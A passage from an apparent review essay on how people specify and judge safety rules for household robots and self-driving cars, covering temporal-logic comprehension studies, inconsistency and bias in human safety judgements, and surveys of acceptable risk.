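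The comparison is also weaker than it would be with 1,246 independent answers. The answers came from seven people, and many came from the same rules, so answers from the same rule were right or wrong together. Workers chose which kind of task to take, and the harder one may have attracted more careful people. Rule-writers took about 22 hours to complete the available tasks, while single-case workers took just over one hour.

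Mandel and colleagues did not consider either method's output ready for direct use, and proposed that experts confirm the crowd's work before a system relies on it. In their 2020 paper, they recommend rules for the simple cases and individual labels for the rest. This seems sensible for a robot too, since "Never carry an open cup on the stairs" is easy to write as a rule, while the best way past a child playing on the rug may depend on details that no menu lists.

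### Rules for a smart home

Millions of people use trigger-action programming systems, according to Huang and Cakmak in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy*. Users can write rules for machines in their homes by picking a trigger and an action, such as "if the front door opens, then turn on the hall light". This simple form hides two distinctions that affect what a rule does.

The first distinction is between an event, which happens at one moment, and a state, which lasts. Suppose the owner writes "if the child enters the living room, stop carrying tea". If the child is already in the room when the robot picks up the cup, she never enters, so nothing triggers the rule. The owner probably meant "while the child is in the living room".

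The second distinction concerns actions. Some are over at once, such as sending a message. Others take time and then finish, such as brewing coffee, and others continue until something ends them, such as keeping a light on. If a rule closes the kitchen gate when the robot picks up a hot cup, one owner may assume that the gate opens again when the robot puts the cup down, while another may expect to need a second rule. In two user studies, Huang and Cakmak found that people were inconsistent about such points.

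People can avoid some of these errors by stating the result they want and leaving the triggers to a program. In *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019), the user states a property and the system translates it into temporal logic. The system then writes trigger-action rules that guarantee the property, or repairs the user's existing rules.

This could help if, for example, the owner never wants the playroom gate open while a hot cup is on the low table. Somebody may open the gate while the cup is there, or the robot may put the cup down while the gate is open. The owner has to think of both cases if she writes the triggers herself, but a program can find them for her if she states the property.

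Zhang and colleagues first studied which properties people wanted to express, then designed AutoTap around the answers. In a second study, novices using AutoTap were significantly more likely to express some, but not all, of the desired behaviours correctly. If a user specifies the wrong property, the resulting program will guarantee that property instead of the one the user wanted.

Other researchers help people find mistakes in rules they have already written. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) presents EUDebug, a tool that points out problems a set of rules may cause together and lets the user run through the rules step by step. In an exploratory study with 15 users, it helped them find and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms. A tool of this kind can detect that two rules conflict, but not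 that a consistent set of rules leaves out the grandmother.

### What "always", "eventually" and "until" mean

AutoTap's users did not have to write temporal logic, but anyone checking a translated rule has to know what it means. The main operators are named with ordinary English words, but their meanings are stricter than in conversation. "Always" means at every moment from now on. "Eventually" means at least once, now or later. "A until B" means that B happens at some point and that A holds at every moment before it.

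| Rule for the robot | What it requires | A common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on | The lid is on at the first moment | The lid stays on |
| Eventually (always docked) | From some moment on, the robot stays in its dock | The first time it docks must be the last |
| Lid on until cup on table | The cup reaches the table, and the lid is on at every moment before that | The cup may never reach the table, or the lid must come off when it does |

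The last rule has a loophole. If the cup is already on the table when the rule takes effect, the robot satisfies the rule immediately and may then carry the cup around without a lid. To cover later trips, the owner would have to apply the rule again every time the robot picks up a cup.

Specialists also get such details wrong. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) wrote formulas to detect dangerous motorway situations in recordings. Most of their early formulas were trivially true for some recordings, for example when the cars were already in danger at the start. They solved the problem by requiring each situation to begin safely.

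Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying such errors after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining temporal logic in a talk, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed. They ran four rounds of tests over two years. In the first, 90 university students wrote questions for one another, which helped reveal difficulties an expert might not expect. They then tested 57 more students and 29 researchers who knew temporal logic, and finally asked 11 students to think aloud while answering. Most questions concerned three coloured lights or a toy locomotive.

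Participants were better at reading rules than writing them. When they translated formulas into English, students made mistakes in 23 to 24 per cent of answers and researchers in 15 per cent. When they translated English into formulas, students made mistakes in 47 per cent of answers and researchers in 28 per cent. All of them had studied temporal logic, so they were better prepared than most robot owners will be.

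The most common mistake in writing rules was leaving out "always". For example, an owner might write "if the child is near, the lid is on" and expect the rule to apply all day. Without "always", the rule covers only the first moment, and the robot may remove the lid a second later. People leave the word out in conversation because listeners infer it.

"Until" caused the most trouble in reading. About half of the students in the second round thought that "A until B" could hold even if B never happened. Others thought that A had to stop when B began. Translating the formula as "red is on until green is on" could hide either mistake, because the translation is correct but doesn't show what the participant thinks "until" means. Greenman and colleagues therefore also showed people specific sequences and asked whether each one obeyed the formula.

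Experts made a subtler mistake when they had to write that a light is on at exactly one moment. Four of the researchers' answers assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time something happens. The same mistake with the robot would be to write "eventually, the robot fills the cup and never fills it again" to mean that it may fill the cup only once. The robot could fill the cup five times and still obey this rule, because it never fills the cup again after the fifth time.

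Familiar words can add to the confusion. The logic language in the second round used "after" to mean "in the next moment", but some students wrote it between two events, as they would in English. Their formulas were valid but didn't mean what they intended. The researchers later renamed the operator "next_state", which sounds less natural but appeared to cause less confusion.

### Approving a faulty rule

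Owners may have less need to write rules themselves in future, because programs can learn rules from labelled traces or translate them from ordinary language. The owner would then only have to approve the result. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well 62 adults do this, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal logic.

Each participant saw 30 pairs of a game map and a rule. In the game, a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who stood still. The rule limited where the blue team could be and when. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

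- The rule is good, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- The rule is faulty, because no plan can obey it.
- The rule is faulty, because some plan obeys it and still loses.

Participants earned extra money for each right answer, but on average only 45 per cent of their answers were right. Random guessing would get 33 per cent right.

The kind of mistake participants made matters more than their average accuracy. They judged good rules correctly more often than not, but when a rule allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. With the robot, the same mistake would mean approving a dangerous rule. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An owner might similarly picture the robot carrying the tea safely round the sofa and approve the rule without checking whether it also allows a route over the child's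 head.

Participants were only very slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. People familiar with formal logic scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. An engineer would therefore gain little by trusting the most confident people.

The format of the rules made no reliable difference either. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, which the reader follows one condition at a time. Many preferred the text, but they didn't judge it more accurately. Participants tended to make more errors on longer and more deeply nested rules, but the increase was not significant. Having to consider everything a rule allows seems to cause more of the difficulty than the symbols do.

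Few researchers had previously tested whether people can understand rules written in temporal logic. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described such rules as understandable to humans, but none included a test in which people other than the authors tried to interpret the rules.

### Building examples before answering

A natural remedy is to make people try out a rule before they judge it. Hurley and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 55 people, using a similar game in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps while avoiding its opponents. Each person judged ten rules as good or faulty. One group answered directly, and the other two had to draw examples first, either three winning routes to support "good" or one losing route to support "faulty". For one of these two groups, a program also rejected any route that broke the rule.

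| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but drawing examples took nearly twice as long. The scores exclude eight people who gave up, for instance by rushing through the questions or drawing meaningless routes. Owners who lose patience will still have robots in their homes, and average accuracy would probably be lower if it included everyone.

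The overall score of 65 per cent does not show that people had improved since 2023, because guessing would have scored 33 per cent on the earlier test, which offered three answers, and 50 per cent on this one, which offered two. Participants beat guessing by about 12 percentage points in the first test and 15 in the second. Hurley and colleagues also used longer rules, with 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49, but wrote the operators as words and did not use "until".

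Drawing routes did reveal misunderstandings. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes broke the rule they were meant to obey. But when a rule was faulty, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They had understood the rule well enough to find three winning routes, and then mistakenly took these as proof that every route would win.

One participant approached the task differently, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and checking whether the rule would prevent it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for cases that a rule fails to prevent, or having a program find them. An owner could do the same by asking how a robot that wanted to spill the tea could do it without breaking her rule.

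An owner's check that is 65 per cent accurate would still offer some protection. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed rules are faulty, and the owner judges good and faulty rules equally well. She will approve about 62 rules, of which 3.5 are faulty. Her check reduces the share of faulty rules from 10 to 5.6 per cent, but she also rejects about 31 good ones. If she tended to approve faulty rules, as Siu and colleagues' participants did, the check would help less or could even increase the share of faulty rules.

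### When a language model explains the rule

Language models can now write the explanation that an owner would read. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), a model turns a written requirement into a formula and briefly explains how each part of the requirement maps to the formula. The paper also discusses a program that draws formulas as timelines. The aim is to let people without training in logic check whether the formula matches what they meant.

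Such an explanation could well help with the errors that Greenman and colleagues found. An owner who was told that the lid rule covers only the first moment would probably notice that "always" was missing. A timeline could show that the cup has to reach the table, which many readers of "until" overlook.

It is less likely to help with the errors Siu and colleagues found, because their English text did not make people better at spotting faulty rules. Hurley and colleagues decided against full translations into ordinary language because earlier experiments by the computer scientist Rick Vinter and others had shown that rules in everyday words encourage people to reason as they do in conversation. In conversation, people fill gaps with what the speaker probably meant. An owner who reads "the robot keeps the lid on until the cup is on the table" will probably assume the lid goes back on for the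 next trip, although the rule doesn't require it.

A language model could instead describe a trip that the rule allows but the owner might not want, such as the robot picking up the cup again and carrying it past the child without a lid. The owner would then judge one trip rather than every trip the rule permits. To test this, researchers would have to give people good and faulty rules, with and without such examples, and count how many faulty rules they approve.

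## Experiments: bias and instability in judgements of danger

An owner's judgement of a single trip with the tea may depend on the day, the wording of the question or whether the cup happened to spill. Psychologists have studied such effects for decades, mainly with questions about medicine, money and disease. Researchers have now begun to look for them in the judgements used to train AI systems.

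### The same question on ten days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of patients, who differed in features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed only the participants who answered at least half of the questions, who were 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second.

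When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals gave their own usual answer about 99 per cent of the time. This rate was 90 per cent for the one pair that clearly divided people in the first study, and 86 to 88 per cent for the three pairs that divided people in the second. (The paper's summary puts the rate of changed answers to controversial pairs at 10 to 18 per cent.) Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

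These figures make single answers look more consistent than they are. If someone gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time and her lapses are independent, her answers on two days will match only 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Some participants varied much more than others, and allowing for this raises the average match to roughly 80 per cent. So if an engineer asks someone a controversial question once, that person would contradict the answer on another day about one time in five.

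Rushing doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. In the second study, people were also prompted to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. An "Are you sure?" button on a robot would probably catch few of these inconsistent answers.

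Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and from that how closely the person rated the two patients. On the controversial pairs, people were less consistent when the ratings were closer. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, but it is a problem for anyone trying to learn a safety limit, because the close calls show where the limit lies.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement came from fitting a model to so few answers, since even models of an artificial participant that followed fixed rules agreed only 89 per cent of the time. Even so, a personal limit learned in one session may reflect that person's judgement less than its designers hope.

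The pattern of wavering on close calls should carry over to robots, since it does not depend on anything specific to kidney allocation, but the rate may differ. These participants chose between strangers, had nothing at stake and faced questions with no right answer, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that judgements about autonomous vehicles could give very different results. A mother deciding how close a robot may come to her own child may well have firmer views, but she will be less attentive than the participants who completed two weeks of sessions.

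### Repeat ratings of harmful text

Few researchers who collect labels for language systems check whether people give the same label twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported such a check. They then asked 16 people to label short texts twice, two weeks apart. Labels of "offensive" or "not offensive" matched 74.4 per cent of the time, and labels for a grammatical question, whether a word referred to something, matched 80.5 per cent of the time, so judgements that didn't involve values also shifted. The researchers had picked texts that earlier raters disagreed about, so ordinary texts would probably give higher figures.

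Hate-speech labels were about as unstable. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), 22 people labelled the same items again after two to eight weeks, and 74.5 per cent of their labels matched. The most consistent person repeated 91.6 per cent of their labels and the least consistent only 20 per cent. The group's majority label matched 88.4 per cent of the time, because individual changes partly cancelled out.

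If a person's lapses are independent, a 74 per cent match means each label reflects her settled view about 85 per cent of the time. She would then have only a 7 per cent chance of labelling all 16 traces in Roy and Huang's pickup example without a lapse, which their program requires.

One way to get steadier data is to drop weak preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot answers again after three days. Their judgements were very inconsistent when they had found one answer only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgements. For a robot, the same filter would remove the trips closest to the limit.

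Wording can change a rating even when the request stays the same. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined harm ratings, from 0 to 100, that 100 people had given to chatbot requests. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Three pairs is a small sample, and people could reasonably see some difference between the two requests.

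The more consistent raters also rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive, but part of this link may arise because two ratings above 80 cannot differ by more than 20 points, so someone who rates nearly everything that high will tend to look consistent. An engineer who removes inconsistent raters may therefore also remove lenient ones, and so choose a stricter tolerance without meaning to.

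### Second thoughts and invented reasons

Some changes in judgement are improvements. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one participant first said that a kidney patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but began to use working hours as a sign of quality of life while comparing two patients aloud. Similarly, a robot's owner might forbid open cups whenever her daughter is in the room, then relax the rule after considering times when her daughter is asleep in her cot.

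Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. They analysed 404 people who answered kidney-allocation questions in three to five sessions and changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Some participants relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. They might have worked out what they valued, or they might have been tired and looking for a short cut. Others kept changing the weight they gave to each feature.

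When training a system, an engineer should follow a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness. Keswani and colleagues could not tell the two apart from people's choices alone, so they recommend collecting people's reasons as well. One type of model, trained separately on each person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group with the least stable answers than for the group with the most stable.

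The reasons people give for their choices can also be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants chose between chatbot answers and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9 per cent of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus and, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

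People probably notice more swaps when they care about the subject. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, they detected between a third and a half of swaps involving their own moral attitudes. The result means that a fluent explanation collected afterwards is poor evidence that the recorded label is the one the person intended. It doesn't undermine the written reasons that improved Mandel and colleagues' hint labels, because those workers wrote a reason as part of giving the answer.

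Wu also trained reward models on chatbot comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10 per cent of labels at random lowered a model's accuracy on test comparisons by less than one percentage point, a drop that would be easy to miss in a routine check. But reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Reversing the closest 30 per cent of comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30 per cent. People waver most on close comparisons, so their mistakes may be more harmful than random ones. However, Wu reversed all of the closest comparisons, and a wavering person would still get many of them right.

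### Judging a trip by how it ended

When the robot carries an open cup past the child and nothing happens, the owner may label the trip safe, even though she would have called the same trip reckless if the cup had tipped. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated the bias with 20 students. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and were told to judge the thinking behind it. They knew everything the decision-maker knew, and also how the operation turned out.

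In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated this case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version.

| Experiment | Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
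| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The gap was larger in the new experiment, perhaps because nobody could compare the two versions. Baron and Hershey's students saw both at different points in the questionnaire, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Across all the cases, they rated the two versions equally in 46 per cent of the matched pairs and favoured the successful version in 44 per cent. The bias also persisted when people rated the same decisions a week apart with different outcomes, in an experiment by Teovanović and colleagues described in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*.

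This bias can lead a robot to treat an action as safe even though it occasionally causes accidents. If passing close to the child spills tea on 2 trips in 100 and the owner labels each trip by its result, she will mark 98 trips as safe. A cost model with the standard label formula would then give the close pass a cost of ln(0.02/0.98), or about −3.9, which is well inside the safe range. But if she accepts at most one spill in 1,000 trips, all 100 trips were unsafe, including the 98 that ended well.

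Outcomes do carry information. Baron and Hershey compare them to cards drawn from a deck, from which a player can learn about the deck only if its make-up is unknown. Two spills in 100 trips are good evidence about the risk R of every close pass. The mistake is to judge each trip by its own result. An engineer could count the spills separately and stop each recording just before its end, so that the owner judges what the robot did without seeing how it turned out.

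### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 students read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22 per cent chose the certain option.

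A project led by Richard Klein repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The results, published in 2014, showed the same effect at roughly half its original strength.

A simpler version affects single risks. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example that people choose differently when given a 90 per cent survival rate than when given a 10 per cent mortality rate. A robot's settings page could state that 998 trips in 1,000 end without a spill or that 2 in 1,000 end with one. If an owner accepts the route in the first wording and refuses it in the second, the company that wrote the page has in effect chosen her tolerance for her. Showing both numbers would make it harder for the company to do this.

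### Causing harm and letting it happen

People often judge harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing, a tendency known as omission bias. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron described a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevented it but could itself kill. They asked people for the highest vaccine risk they would accept for their own child. Any risk below 10 in 10,000 would make the child less likely to die, but many people set a much lower limit, on average about 5 in 10,000.

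The evidence for the bias is mixed. In 2003, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb reported little sign of it when they asked similar vaccination questions in other ways. People also waver about such choices. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save more.

A household robot would face this problem whenever doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose someone has left a mug of hot tea at the edge of a low table, near a child. If the robot picks it up, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will spill on the child. If the robot leaves it there, there is a 5 in 1,000 chance that she will pull it down on herself. An owner who minds a burn the robot causes much more than one it fails to prevent will label the pickup unsafe, and the robot will learn to leave the mug alone.

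An operator might judge a machine differently from a person. In experiments that Bertram Malle and colleagues published in 2015, people expected robots more than humans to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed robots more than humans for not doing so. Labels about what a careful human helper should do may therefore be a poor substitute for labels about what a robot should do.

### Small chances and dreaded hazards

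When an outcome is vivid, people may give little weight to how likely it is. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1 per cent chance of a shock and only $10 for a 99 per cent chance. Other students would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance.

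This finding is less secure than the framing effect. A second replication project led by Klein, published in 2018, repeated a related experiment from the same paper, in which people chose between money and a kiss from a film star. It did not find the effect. But the online workers in Mandel and colleagues' driving game showed a similar neglect of probability. If an owner marks a route that spills once in 50 trips and a route that spills once in 5,000 as equally unsafe, the robot can't use her labels to choose the better route when it has to take one of them.

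Other features of a hazard influence how risky it seems. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on this in 1987. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many scales, and found that most of the ratings reduced to two broad factors. "Dread" covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic or unfairly distributed. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters and students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

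Ignorance of the death toll explains only part of this gap. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths, but the lay groups' rankings did not follow even the groups' own estimates. The lay groups seem to have meant something broader by "risk". The factors are less useful for predicting individual judgements, though. Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that they account for most of the variation in ratings averaged across many people, but only about a fifth of the variation between individuals.

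The owner of a household robot might call a trip unsafe because the robot is new, she cannot see how it works, and she cannot feel when its grip is about to slip. She might still estimate the chance of a spill quite accurately. An engineer who reads her label as an estimate of R would then conclude that she has overestimated the danger.

### Judging machines from a seat, a screen or a story

A common proposal for self-driving cars is to copy the owner's driving style. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu et al., 2017) tested whether people want this. Fifteen people drove in a simulator and later rode in simulated autonomous cars with different styles, including their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs, although they drove more aggressively than that.

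A car that learned from these people's demonstrations would therefore drive too boldly for them. Asking them "Should it drive like you?" would not reveal the problem, because they would sincerely say yes. The evidence is limited because the sample was small and nobody could be hurt in a simulator crash. But the result is consistent with the example of the mother who carries tea over her daughter's head and may be horrified to see a robot do the same.

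Whether people judge a machine's accident more harshly than a person's depends on what they are asked and on the situation. Peng Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that people rated a crash as more severe when a self-driving car had caused it than when a human driver had, even when the injuries were the same. In 2020, Awad and colleagues asked participants about cars in which a human and a machine shared control. If only one made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, but if both did, they blamed the machine less. Similarly, a robot's owner who thinks she should have pressed stop might blame herself for a spill and leave the robot's route marked as safe.

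Most safety labels come from people who watch a recording, and seeing a robot on a screen may differ from sharing a room with it. In a 2006 pilot study, Sarah Woods and colleagues had each participant watch videos of a robot fetching an object and experience the scene live, in either order. Participants' opinions about which direction the robot should approach from showed moderate to high agreement between the video and live versions. Recordings may be good enough for questions about approach and comfort.

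The format seems to matter more when someone could die. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues (2014) and Kathryn Francis and colleagues (2016) found that people were more likely to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than when they read about the same dilemma. These results suggest that an owner who answers a written question may choose differently with the robot in front of her. They don't show which format gives the better safety label, because the participants were acting rather than judging a machine.

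### Errors to correct or concerns to respect

One argument for correcting these effects is that they can lead to more injuries. Suppose that in 100,000 homes, parents carrying tea burn 40 children a year, and robots doing the same work would burn 10. If families refuse the robots because a burn from a machine feels worse, 30 more children are burned each year, and it makes no difference to those children whether a parent or a robot spilled the tea. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that governments should not spend heavily on regulating vivid but unlikely dangers while more common ones go unaddressed. The framing results strengthen this case, since no set of values could justify opposite answers to the same facts.

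The opposing view is that a count of burns leaves out things reasonable people care about. A parent carrying tea can stop when her child runs towards her, but she gives up that control when the robot carries it. If the ten burns happen to visiting children, their parents never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the robot. The figure of ten is also an estimate for a new machine. A faulty software update could make every robot drop its cup on the same morning, a risk that does not exist when parents carry the tea. Slovic argued that public attitudes to risk contain error but also legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually omit.

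Outcome bias shows how hard it can be to say what counts as an error. Baron and Hershey argue that the outcome is irrelevant to the quality of a decision if the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew, and the students they asked agreed in principle. But when Aiyer and colleagues asked their participants whether the outcome should count, only 44 of 705 said it should not. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

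A practical test is to show the owner both versions of a question and ask whether she still wants to answer them differently. She will probably want the same limit whether the question gives the number of spills or the number of safe trips, in which case the engineer can treat the earlier difference as a mistake. If she knows that the robot would burn fewer children than she would and still wants it to stay further away from them than she does, she has stated a tolerance, τ, and more data about R would not address it.

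Omission bias is harder to settle this way, because many people who see both numbers, including many philosophers, still think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The engineer has no grounds for calling that a mistake. But for the mug on the low table, he can tell the owner that in 1,000 such situations, forbidding the pickup would prevent one burn and allow five, and ask whether she wants that.

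## Surveys and ratings: how much risk people accept and where they disagree

A mother who wants the robot to stay two metres from her daughter may be stricter or more lenient than most parents, and an experiment on a few dozen people is too small to show which. Researchers have used surveys and large collections of ratings to study how tolerance for risk varies across a population. Much of this work concerns self-driving cars, chatbots and image generators. The figures don't apply to a household robot, but an engineer who surveyed robot owners would face many of the same problems.

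### How safe a self-driving car has to be

Few people could say how many deaths a year they would accept from self-driving cars, so Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 participants in China to rate a series of given death rates, such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes". Participants marked each rate as one they would never accept, find hard to accept, find easy to accept or fully accept. The rates described traffic with human drivers for 239 participants and self-driving traffic for the other 260.

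The researchers then compared the death rates that the same share of each group found easy to accept or fully acceptable. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The table shows the rates that half of each group accepted.

| Road deaths per million people per year | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated or recorded rate at the time | 188 | 85 |
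| Accepted by half, human drivers | 2.1 | 10 |
| Accepted by half, self-driving vehicles | 0.5 | 2.2 |

At this level of acceptance, self-driving vehicles had to be 4.2 times as safe in China and 4.5 times in South Korea. Averaged over several levels, the ratios were 4.7 and 5.5. They were lower for less serious harm, at 3.5 in both countries for crashes that only damaged property. The ratios come from comparing two groups, each of which knew about only one kind of vehicle, so no participant asked for a car four or five times as safe.

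The absolute limits are hard to take literally. Half of the Chinese participants would not accept even a ninetieth of the estimated death rate on their own roads, yet people use those roads every day. Liu and colleagues suggest that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they need to travel. If an engineer asked a robot's owner for an acceptable rate of spills in the same way, the owner might well name a rate lower than her own.

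The ratio is more trustworthy than the limits because if people exaggerate their strictness by the same factor for both kinds of vehicle, the exaggeration cancels out in the ratio. But interviewers recruited people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, so the samples don't represent either country. Many people also struggle to distinguish between very small probabilities.

A second method produced a similar result. Korean students imagined taking a taxi and rated their willingness to ride from 1 to 10. The average was 6.1 for a human driver with an average safety record and 4.6 for a self-driving taxi with the same record. Another 120 people read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. Their average was 5.6, not significantly different from the rating for the human driver, but they still reported more fear and dread (5.4 compared with 3.5).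 The better safety record seems to have made people more willing to ride, but not comfortable doing so.

### Drivers who rate themselves above average

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans how safe a car from Uber or Lyft would have to be before they would ride in it. Respondents answered on a slider from 0, meaning as many accidents as the average driver, to 100, meaning no accidents. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver with a known record. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The Chinese demand for a car four to five times as safe would be 75 to 80 on this scale.

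Participants also estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 per cent. This could be partly right, because a small number of terrible drivers could cause most accidents and leave the majority better than average. The researchers therefore asked another 896 people to rank themselves among US drivers, and the median person claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of them. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half, so many of these people must have been mistaken.

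The second survey's question about cars was confusing, though. It asked how much safer a car would have to be before people would buy one, but it explained "safer" using lifetime chances of dying in a crash and then asked for the answer as a rank among drivers. A car that is safer than 80 per cent of drivers doesn't necessarily prevent 80 per cent of accidents, and converting one figure into the other requires knowing how accidents are spread across drivers.

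In both surveys, people who thought highly of their own driving demanded more of a self-driving car. In the first, people who put themselves above the 75 per cent mark had less than a quarter of the odds of accepting a car at that mark. The question format may explain part of this link, since people answered both questions on the same kind of slider and some may favour high numbers.

An experiment with 1,925 online workers casts doubt on overconfidence as the cause. Half of them first read that people tend to overrate themselves. This lowered their average self-ranking from 73 to 61, and they also demanded less of human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Pointing out an owner's own mistakes, such as how often she spills tea, may therefore not persuade her to relax her limits.

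Demanding more than average safety can be reasonable, because the average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. Shariff and colleagues point out that an extremely safe driver would gain no safety from a car that is only 10 per cent safer than average. Similarly, a parent who never carries tea near her child would gain no safety from a robot that spills it slightly less often than most parents do.

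### Stated demands and actual rides

Many people now ride in the kind of car that survey respondents said they would refuse to ride in. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in early 2026. Public fear has fallen more slowly than use has grown. In polls by the American Automobile Association, 73 per cent of Americans said in April 2018 that they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and about six in ten drivers were still afraid in 2025.

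These rides don't show that the surveys were wrong. Eleven per cent of American adults is nearly 30 million people, so a company could fill its cars with only the least demanding people. The cars may also meet the stricter demands. In Waymo's own comparisons, its cars' rate of injury crashes is roughly 80 per cent below that of human drivers, which makes them about five times as safe on that measure. It is harder to establish whether they are five times as safe for fatal crashes, because those are rare and a reliable comparison needs far more miles.

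Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, perhaps because it is convenient or because a friend tried it first, but the pedestrians it passes don't choose to be near it. Ride counts are therefore some evidence of how much risk passengers accept, but not of how much pedestrians accept. Sales figures for a household robot would similarly leave out the views of people who didn't buy it, such as a toddler or a visiting grandmother.

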